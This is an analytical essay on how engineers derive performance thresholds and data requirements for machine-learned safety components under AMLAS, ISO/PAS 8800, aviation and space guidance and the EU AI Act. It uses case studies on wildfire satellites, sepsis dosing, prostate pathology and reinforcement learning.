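AMLAS requires engineers to derive requirements but gives them little help in doing so, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge. Pai finds a similar gap in aviation guidance, which does not explain how to derive measures and values from a safety objective. SMIRK illustrates the consequence, because its team completed all six AMLAS stages but took a central threshold from an example that gives no derivation for it either.

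AMLAS can be defended as guidance for arguing a safety case, since no general method could supply the right threshold for every system. Its argument pattern separates the claim that the requirements are valid from the claim that the model satisfies them, and calls for evidence for each. A reviewer of SMIRK can therefore see that the validity claim rests on workshops and an inspection, and can reject that evidence as too weak. This is an advantage over a safety case that reports only test results. But the pattern does not specify how strong the evidence must be, so a team can complete it and still have poorly justified thresholds.

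Later work from York supplies some methods that help engineers state requirements precisely and find missing conditions, including the sentence structure for requirements, partial operational domains and situation coverage. These methods help less with thresholds, as the unexplained change from 0.973 to 0.889 in the lane-centring study shows. Pai does provide a calculation, but its result for a single image depends on errors being independent.

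Another objection is that some concepts cannot be specified. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe "pedestrian" as inherently unspecifiable, which would make it impossible to prove that any set of requirements captures it. They suggest partial specification, in which engineers state some properties that a correct answer must have, for example by describing a human body as a moving wireframe, and accept that the description is incomplete.

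SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly is a small partial specification that can remove an impossible detection but cannot recover a missed person. A rule that changing someone's clothes must not change the result would be more useful here, because testers could put the same figure in different clothes and compare the results. Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that deciding when a partial specification is sufficient is difficult, and they expect monitoring during use to cover some of the gaps.

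Paterson and colleagues, who created AMLAS, accept several of these points. They list precise measures and the safety justification of data properties as open questions. In SMIRK, for example, no argument links the 12.5% share of children in the data to an acceptable miss rate for children. Paterson and colleagues also ask how monitoring can ensure that requirements and evidence remain valid throughout a system's life. Checking the component against its requirements during use would not be enough, because changes in the environment or the organisation can make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

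AMLAS evidence is also complex and resource-intensive to produce and validate, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. SMIRK's experience is consistent with this, as its two-year project covered only one pedestrian on an empty road. However, its detailed records let outsiders find the problem with the construction worker, which does not show in the overall miss rate.

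There is still little independent evidence about AMLAS. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK among a few driving systems to which researchers have applied AMLAS or related methods. It describes existing approaches as hard to apply to newer driving models that follow instructions in ordinary language. Paterson and colleagues welcome independent studies such as SMIRK and are evaluating the method in further case studies. No published study seems to have compared the requirements that teams derive with and without AMLAS, so its effect on the quality of requirements remains unmeasured.

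## Satellite fire detection, medicine and other kinds of learning

A car or an aircraft needs a certain distance to stop, so its detector has to work from at least that far away. A satellite that looks for wildfires or a program that recommends drug doses has no such distance, so its engineers have to base acceptable error rates on something else, usually the record of an existing service or the judgement of experts.

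### The wildfire alert

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites over Oregon. A neural network on each satellite marks the burning areas in an image, and the satellite sends a short text alert before it sends any pictures. Transmitting 30 alerts takes 0.12 seconds, whereas transmitting 30 images takes about eight minutes.

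The safety process identified two hazards: emergency services may miss a fire, or they may go to one that doesn't exist. They lead to four system requirements, three of which apply partly to the model:

| Hazard | System requirement | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate a wildfire within 200 metres of its true position | MLSR1: mark no point 6 or more pixels outside the real fire |
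| Missed fire | Inform emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures | MLSR2: identify 95% of fires above a published intensity threshold |
| False alert | Raise no more false alerts in the area than the current service | MLSR3: raise at most 52 false alerts a month |

Only MLSR1 comes from geometry. Each pixel covers 30 metres of ground, so six pixels span 180 metres. The other two figures come from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service, which misses about 5% of fires. According to the project's own guidance, the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, performance at least as good as that of FIRMS is safe.

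That reasoning requires both figures to cover the same area, and in MLSR3 they do not. FIRMS raises about 52 false alerts a month across the whole United States, but MLSR3 allows 52 in Oregon alone, which covers about 2.6% of the country. Oregon's share by area would be one or two a month, or about seven even if its density of false alerts were five times the national average.

MLSR2 also has a gap, because it applies only to fires that the instrument captures. According to the published design, the satellite moves at 7.14 kilometres a second and the model processes an image every five seconds, so the satellite travels 35.7 kilometres between images. Each image covers 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres. If those figures are right, at least three kilometres of ground between consecutive images is not captured, and a fire there would not count as missed under MLSR2.

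Hawkins and colleagues assign the three-hour limit to the rest of the system, because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how fast messages travel. But it also depends on the model's scope, which excludes fires at night and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. A fire that starts at dusk could burn until morning without the model violating any requirement, so another source of alerts has to cover the night. The University of York limits the system requirements to "visible" fires, which also excludes fires hidden by cloud.

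### The wildfire data

A fourth requirement, MLSR4, applies the other three requirements across five types of land, three sizes of fire, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons. These conditions form 1,800 combinations, and the data requirements call for samples of each.

The ten data requirements closely follow those for the pedestrian crossing. For example, a label must include the entire fire and may extend at most six pixels beyond it. This tolerance alone equals the whole error that MLSR1 allows. If a label extends six pixels beyond the fire and the model's output extends nearly six pixels beyond the label, the alert could be off by almost 360 metres.

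The developers trained the model on satellite images of South America from 2018, mainly because every pixel was already labelled. Software had generated the labels, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that it may have marked intense heat in cities as fire. One data requirement is that every image with a fire must be correctly labelled. The team found a small amount of error and accepted it as a common limitation of large datasets.

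### What the wildfire tests showed

In the main internal test, the model examined 1,000 image tiles of 48 by 48 pixels. It missed eight fires and raised no false alerts, so the team concluded that it finds 99.2% of fires. The team calculated this figure from all 1,000 tiles, including any without a fire. If fewer than 160 tiles contained a fire, the miss rate would exceed 5%.

The absence of false alerts is also weaker evidence than it seems. The test counted a false positive only if the overlap score for the area without fire fell below 0.99. In a tile of 2,304 pixels, the model could wrongly mark 23 pixels, about two hectares, as fire and still pass.

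The sample is also small. Oregon covers about 250,000 square kilometres, or some 120,000 tiles. If 1,000 independent tiles produce no false alerts, the false-alert rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to 360 false alerts each time the satellites scan the state.

A separate organisation chose the verification images, taking one region for each type of land, such as New Zealand for temperate rainforest and Tokyo for urban land. Every urban image failed because of many false detections. One other image failed because the marked area did not line up with the fire, and the team could not explain why.

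Verification therefore found a weakness that the internal tests had missed, as AMLAS intends it to. The labels may be the cause, since a model trained on hot buildings labelled as fires would tend to report such buildings as fires. Hawkins and colleagues record urban areas as a limitation of use. But MLSR4 includes urban land, so the requirement has to change too, and the system has to suppress or check alerts from Oregon's cities.

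The verification images also included no fires between 30 and 100 metres long, although MLSR4 covers them. The team chose only fires shorter than 30 metres, which are outside the model's scope, and fires longer than 100 metres.

Finally, the team ran the model on satellite hardware with real images of Oregon. It had no reliable record of the true fires, so people judged the results by eye, using three levels of strictness:

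| Judgement | Missed fires | False alerts | False alerts as a share of 921 detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 10.4% |

(The paper prints the last two shares as 2.85% and 9.44%, which do not follow from the division it describes.)

The paper concludes that the model "marginally missed" the limit of 52 false alerts under the critical judgement and met it under the other two. But the limit is for a month, and the paper describes the 921 detections as coming from one satellite pass. Two such passes would break the limit even under the moderate judgement. It is fairer to compare the shares of detections that are false alerts, and the share for FIRMS is about 1%. By that measure, the model meets the requirement only if the judges are generous.

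The model also cannot distinguish a wildfire from a controlled fire. According to the University of York, the designers handled this outside the model by sending a compressed image with each alert so that an expert on the ground can check it. This check could justify allowing more false alerts, but the engineers would need to estimate how many alerts the expert can check and how many errors would remain afterward.

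### Unsafe doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but do not agree on the right doses, so engineers cannot require a model to choose the correct dose 95% of the time. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, instead define decisions that are clearly dangerous.

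They studied the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of both treatments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Clinical experts used their own judgement and the medical literature to define four scenarios of too much or too little treatment. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury:

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | How often doctors made the decision |
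|---|---|---|---|
| A: blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B: blood pressure above 95 | Highest dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.9% |
| D: normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

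The last column shows how hard it is to define "unsafe". Doctors made the "unsafe" choice in more than half the cases in A and C. Some of these choices may be mistakes, but others may be sound, because the patients concerned tended to be less ill and the records probably include some who were receiving end-of-life care. There is also no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated their comparison over a range of thresholds.

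The original model earned a reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched one of the four scenarios, then trained the model again. They found the figure of 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the model's behaviour. The results, out of 984,269 decision points, were:

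| Who decided | Unsafe decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original model | 20,079 | 7% fewer |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The retrained model still recommends an unsafe decision in 1.9% of cases, because the penalty discourages unsafe decisions without forbidding them. Since simple measurements define all four scenarios, ordinary software could check each recommendation and withhold the dangerous ones. But a strict rule would also block justified exceptions, such as a patient with bleeding around the brain who needs unusually high blood pressure, so doctors would need to be able to override it.

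The study sets no acceptable rate of unsafe decisions, so there is no threshold for the model to pass or fail. Doing better than doctors is a poor benchmark in scenarios where doctors' own choices are so hard to interpret. The counts of unsafe decisions also come from the records used for training, and the researchers did not examine what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions. The project omits the data and deployment stages of AMLAS. It does show that clinical knowledge can become a measurable constraint when nobody knows the right answer.

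### A correct result with an incomplete map

Paige Prostate Suite examines images of prostate tissue for cancer. If it finds any, it shows the pathologist a map of the suspicious areas, a grade, and an estimate of the tumour's length. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) analysed how hospitals in England use the software. They mapped the clinical workflow and asked what would happen if each output were missing, unwanted, late or wrong.

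One of the eight identified hazards is a correct positive result with an under-annotated map, which marks only part of the tumour. This result would pass a test of whether the tool classifies slides correctly. But the tool calculates the tumour's length from the map, and doctors use that length, among other things, to decide whether a patient can safely delay treatment.

Jia and colleagues describe this hazard as a more refined definition than the one used in development, so Paterson and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they cite it as a hazard that nobody identified during design. Jia and colleagues rate its probability as low and its severity as minor, partly because a pathologist makes the final decision.

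The cancer detector learned from slides labelled only as benign or cancerous, and those labels cannot be used to measure how much of a tumour the map covers. To test a requirement that addresses the hazard, such as "the map must include at least 90% of the tumour's length", engineers would need slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours.

The workflow also affects how much a missed slide matters. One of the hospitals cuts three sections from each tissue sample and spreads them over two slides, so a tumour missed on one slide may be found on the other. Some laboratories put all three sections on a single slide, so the same miss rate per slide could lead to more missed cancers there, much as a car with fewer camera frames has fewer chances to detect a pedestrian.

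*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives later results from the hospitals. Pathologists assessed 386 patients without the tool, then saw its output and changed the diagnosis or grade of 21. Five of these changes could have affected treatment. The tool's grade matched the pathologist's initial grade in 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital and 50 of 98 at another, so disagreement over grades, another of the eight hazards, is common. These figures do not measure how complete the maps are.

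In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds healthcare-specific considerations to the six stages of AMLAS, which developers should review alongside the main method. The prostate tool shows why such additions are useful, because a description of the "operating environment" in a hospital has to include laboratory routines and other software as well as patients.

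### People near a robot arm

Some engineers doubt that anyone can derive a performance threshold for a model in advance. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near but keep working when an automated vehicle does. They start from the requirement that a forceful collision with a person be improbable, but state that it is "impossible to derive definite safety requirements" for the model's performance. They propose to improve the specification during development.

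But they do give measurable limits for the people the system must detect, including a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and a hand speed of 2 metres a second. These limits are enough for part of a derivation. If the system took one second to detect a person and stop the arm, a walking person would cover 1.6 metres in that time. The monitored area would therefore have to extend at least 1.6 metres beyond the arm's reach, and further to allow for an outstretched hand.

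The tolerable miss rate is harder to derive. Developers can start with a provisional figure and revise it, as AMLAS also allows, provided they record the reason for each revision.

### When there is no dataset to specify

In supervised learning, engineers can write data requirements before anyone trains the model. Reinforcement learning disrupts this order, because the model usually produces its own data by trying actions in a simulator. A model that learns early to avoid narrow passages will collect little experience of them. The reward also affects which actions the model tries, but developers design the reward in stage 4 of AMLAS, after they have specified the data in stage 3.

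AMLAS-RL, the adaptation that York researchers present in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, replaces the three datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. It applies the four data properties mainly to the simulator:

| Property | Meaning for a simulator and training plan |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated sensor readings match those of the real system |
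| Completeness | The simulator covers the operating environment |
| Accuracy | Simulated movements follow real physics |
| Balance | Training explores widely and returns to situations where needed |

The AI Clinician learned from existing hospital records rather than a simulator, so engineers can still check whether the records cover the right patients. But the recorded doses are the ones doctors chose, so engineers cannot treat them as correct labels.

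The second change concerns the safety requirements. A single steering command is seldom safe or unsafe by itself, so engineers have to judge whole sequences of actions. If the model controls the entire vehicle, its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. In the worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The verification team tested it from random starting points and from points close to the obstacle. It also used model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour:

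| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and the researchers advise returning to stage 3. Its success rate from random starts is also uncertain, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would do at least this well in 500 trials about 11% of the time.

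The average time in unsafe zones is the wrong measure because the requirement limits the vehicle's time there, not an average over missions. A vehicle that spent 62 steps in unsafe zones on every fourth mission and none on the others would average 15.5 steps per mission and seem compliant.

The formal requirements also contain an error. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival at the goal as state 3, but the printed formulas swap the two. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the reported results fit the intended meaning. Still, a reviewer who checked the formulas against the written requirements should have caught it.

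The example does not test the hardest of the four properties, accuracy. The researchers treat the simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle's world, and they did not run the deployment stage. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, where differences between simulation and reality will matter. They also mention an earlier project on a small self-driving car, which applied three stages of AMLAS to a finished model.

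Paterson and colleagues set aside generative models, such as those that write text. For these models, both the error measure and the range of conditions are hard to state. Testers can count how often a model misses a stop sign, because the sign is either in the image or not. But a question may have thousands of acceptable answers and many harmful ones, and users can ask about almost anything. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a safety argument for AI systems that starts from the whole system. For a generative model inside a larger product, starting there would at least let engineers state which outcomes are unacceptable, as the doctors did for sepsis, before they try to define a correct output.

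## What standards and law require

AMLAS is voluntary, but anyone who sells cars, aircraft or medical devices must satisfy regulators, who rely on laws and industry standards. Under most of these rules, developers must justify their requirements and use suitable data, but have to work out for themselves how to derive those requirements.

### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization issued it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, a voluntary document that needs less agreement than a full international standard. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's main requirements and applies them to the stop-sign detector. Hawkins, who co-created AMLAS, wrote the use case for the British Standards Institution.

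Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must trace each AI safety requirement to its origin, such as a vehicle requirement, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. They must also justify that these requirements are reasonable, but none of the specification's listed requirements prescribes a calculation. In the use case Hawkins describes, the vehicle's safety analysis produces a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not state that number, so readers cannot check whether detecting signs in 95% of frames is enough to meet it.

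ISO/PAS 8800 adds three main things to AMLAS. The first is a safety analysis of the data set. AMLAS derives data requirements from the ML safety requirements, whereas this analysis starts from possible weaknesses in the data and identifies their causes and how they could make the system unsafe. For example, camera crews may stay indoors in heavy rain, leaving the data set with too few images of wet roads. A data requirement to film in the rain would address this. The use case does not include a worked example of such an analysis.

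Developers must also tell the vehicle's engineers about any conditions in which the AI system does not meet its requirements. AMLAS calls for similar feedback about new failure modes. In the use case, the detector reaches the required mean average precision of 0.90 only up to a haze density of 0.5. The developers would have to report denser fog as a known weakness, and the engineers could then prevent the car from driving itself in those conditions.

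The third addition requires testers to choose their cases by established methods, such as testing at the limits of each range, and to set a pass or fail criterion for each case.

### From safety requirement to data requirement

The use case has the same safety requirements as the journal article by Paterson and colleagues: SR1 to SR3 for the component, and MLR1 and MLR2 for the model. Hawkins derives five data requirements and describes how the team checks each one:

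| Data requirement | Check or remedy |
|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of those from the car's camera | The data come from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The images are German, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples |
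| DR4: every UK sign has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife signs and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: the data include each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | The team adds synthetic images, using formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain |

The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, while DR5 requires up to 74,304 combinations of sign and conditions. If each image shows one sign, the images can cover at most 70% of those combinations. After the team sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, an average of fewer than 1,000 per kind of sign remain for development. To meet DR5, the team would need either many synthetic images or an argument that many combinations are not viable, but Hawkins reports a shortage only of images showing heavy rain.

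The numbers of images and classes match those of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of close crops of single signs. If that is the source, the images cannot show whether a detector finds a sign 80 metres away in a full street scene.

Two of the other data requirements also have gaps. Hawkins explains in a footnote that DR1 covers where the camera is mounted on the car, but the check covers only the camera's performance and resolution. DR4 has no clear origin in the safety requirements, so developers would struggle to trace it to them, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

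SR2 is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false detections. But the sentence could also mean that a false detection probability of up to 99% per frame is acceptable. A template with a separate field for the probability would prevent this ambiguity.

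The software that prepares images for the detector may also reject some, for example because they are too dark. Suppose it rejects 10% of the frames that contain a stop sign, and the detector finds the sign in 95% of the rest. The car then detects the sign in only 85.5% of all frames that contain one, although it would appear to meet SR1 in a test that used only accepted frames. The requirements should therefore limit how many frames the software can reject, or count rejected frames as misses.

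### Aircraft

Pai expects regulators to give learned components both a failure budget, as for hardware, and a design assurance level, as for software. Engineers would then have to turn the budget into a requirement on a model. Pai found that the guidance available in 2025 did not cover this step.

EASA's March 2024 guidance leaves open the method for deriving requirements. The agency put a new version out for comment in 2026. EASA has also funded research on data completeness and representativeness through the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project. This research can help an applicant show that the data cover the operational design domain. Deriving an acceptable miss rate from a failure budget is a separate problem, because a model trained on data that cover every condition can still miss too many signs.

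The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing a process standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024, and was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard does not seem to have appeared by early December.

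Pai's work has influenced the committee, so the final text may include a method for this step. Until then, applicants have to propose their own derivation and persuade the authority to accept it.

### The space handbook

The machine-learning handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2024) contains guidelines rather than binding requirements. An ECSS chart (2025) lists a standard on the subject, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, which seems to be in preparation.

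The handbook's most distinctive rule is that developers should use the test set only once and never add augmented data to it, such as photographs with artificial fog. Hawkins allows altered images in the verification data when real ones are unavailable. The handbook's stricter rule prevents an error in the fog software from affecting both training and testing, but a team with no real images of fog could not test its detector in fog.

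The rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the handbook. ECSS acknowledges that real data are rarely available in space projects, so developers often have to rely on simulations. It considers augmented images closer to reality than fully simulated ones, yet it does not expressly exclude fully simulated images from the test set. Teams could instead allow both kinds in the test set and report the results separately from those on real images.

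According to ECSS, developers commonly keep 10% of their data for testing when they have fewer than 10,000 samples, and 1% may be enough when they have more than a million. These percentages do not ensure that the test set is large enough to support a safety requirement. Ten per cent of 10,000 images is 1,000, which is enough to show 95% recall in at most 16 separate conditions, at 59 images each. One per cent of a million is 10,000, well below the 26,393 samples that Pai calculates for the runway-sign network. Developers should work out the size of the test set first and use the remaining data for training.

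### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its Article 10 sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They need to be complete and without errors only "to the best extent possible". Developers judge these qualities in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

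The qualifying words matter because hardly any large data set could have met the Commission's original proposal, which would have required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. In KITTI, for instance, at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10 still omits the qualifiers, so a developer who read only the summary would think the duty was stricter than it is.

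But the qualifiers make the duty hard to test, just as "sufficient range" does in the pedestrian-crossing requirements. Article 10 does not specify how many foggy images are sufficient or how much relabelling is possible. An inspector can still ask for some documents, because developers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, examine possible biases and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

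Article 10 also allows developers to meet the criteria with a combination of data sets rather than with each one separately. This is useful because training and test data often need different proportions of rare cases, but a literal reading could also permit a serious gap. In SMIRK, children made up 12.5% of the pedestrians across all three data sets, although the development data contained none. The combined data might count as sufficiently representative even though the model never learned from an image of a child.

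### Which products it covers, and when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the AI Act lists individually, such as safety components in road traffic management. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The EU cites the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

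Article 10 does not apply to all those products in the same way. The AI Act divides their safety laws into two groups, Section A and Section B, and applies directly only to products in Section A:

| Product | How the data duties reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that require outside assessment | Directly (Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as robot arms | Through new requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law (Section B) | By 2 August 2028 |
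| Aircraft | Through aviation rules, whose authors must take the AI Act's requirements into account (Section B) | Depends on those rules |
| Cars | Through vehicle rules, in a similar way (Section B) | Depends on those rules |

Article 10 therefore does not directly bind the makers of the pedestrian and runway-sign detectors, but it could bind the makers of a cancer-detection tool that hospitals in the EU use. Even for Section A products, the Commission can limit particular duties where the safety law covering the product gives equivalent protection.

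Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers who retrain a model on new data will have to decide whether that counts as a significant design change.

### The data standard

If a product meets a harmonised European standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the product also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft for Article 10 is prEN 18284. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page, it will define metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct.

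*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. Davenport leads the working group writing the draft. The outline covers how teams govern, collect, label, release and maintain data. It also covers the "semantic independence" of test data, which could help prevent unfair tests on video. Two frames of the same faded stop sign are different files, but training on one and testing on the other would not be a fair test.

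The data standard seems to be unfinished. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that the responsible committee had a new timetable with strict time limits for resolving comments. A later list of the main published standards, from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, includes a quality-management standard for the AI Act but not the data standard.

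The European committee has been considering two of the existing international standards on data quality for adoption. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* page describes data-quality measures and guidance on reporting them. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* page describes requirements for managing data quality, but states that the document does not define detailed processes, methods or metrics. A company that follows the second standard could therefore still have to decide how many images of pedestrians in fog it needs.

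### How the terms compare

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the data properties that matter for safety, and Hawkins uses the four from AMLAS. The other documents use overlapping terms:

| AMLAS | EU AI Act, Article 10 | Draft standard prEN 18284 | Space handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevant; takes account of the setting of use | Relevance | Relevance and fitness |
| Completeness | Complete to the best extent possible; sufficiently representative | Completeness; representativeness | Representativeness, by comparison with the operational design domain |
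| Accuracy | Free of errors to the best extent possible | Correctness | Accuracy |
| Balance | No direct equivalent; appropriate statistical properties and checks for bias | No direct equivalent in its published scope | No direct equivalent; checks for bias |
| No direct equivalent | Records of where data came from | Not named in its published scope | Traceability, timeliness, accessibility, consistency and usability |

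In AMLAS, data are "complete" if they cover the required conditions, whereas ECSS uses the word for data without missing values, which it treats as part of usability. A set of hospital records with every field filled in would be complete in the ECSS sense even if it included hardly any women. Article 10 does not define the word, so a developer should state which meaning a data requirement uses and preferably test for both.

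"Representative" and "balanced" can conflict, because a data set that matches the small share of children among pedestrians cannot also contain equal numbers of children and adults. A team that uses a separate data set for each aim has to specify what each set is for.

### Fixed numbers or a safety argument

Rule-makers could avoid much of this vagueness by setting numerical limits, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or a maximum share of wrong labels. Inspectors could then apply the same test to every manufacturer. Without such limits, two companies could sell detectors with very different miss rates because each company's own assessor had accepted its justification.

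It is difficult to set a threshold in law because the right value depends on the rest of the system. If misses are independent, the runway-sign network can miss up to 8.3% of images when the software requires seven detections out of 12, and up to 17.3% when it requires five. A legal limit of 10% would be too loose for the first design and needlessly strict for the second. It could also discourage developers from calculating the limit their own design needs.

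Davenport says the working group decided not to standardise the AI Act's permission to use sensitive personal data to correct bias, partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently representative" is similarly hard to standardise, but the group cannot leave it out because it is part of a duty.

SMIRK provides evidence both for and against putting numbers in standards. Its developers took their 93% accuracy threshold from an example in AMLAS that was never meant as a general limit, so a number in an official standard would probably spread even faster. But they used it because they had no method for deriving their own. Letting developers set thresholds in the safety argument works only if assessors reject those that have no derivation.

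It would be better for rule-makers to set the numbers that do not depend on a component's design. They could specify a tolerable rate of harm for the whole vehicle, as aviation does for failures, and a minimum level of confidence for tests. Developers would choose the model's threshold but would have to show every step of the calculation.

The same approach would work for labels. A rule could require developers to measure the labelling errors and allow for them in the test result, instead of fixing a maximum error rate. Suppose labellers overlook 3% of pedestrians and a detector finds 97% of those they labelled. In the worst case, the detector misses all the unlabelled pedestrians, so its true recall is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%. It would then fail a 95% requirement that it appeared to pass, and the developers would have to improve either the labels or the detector.
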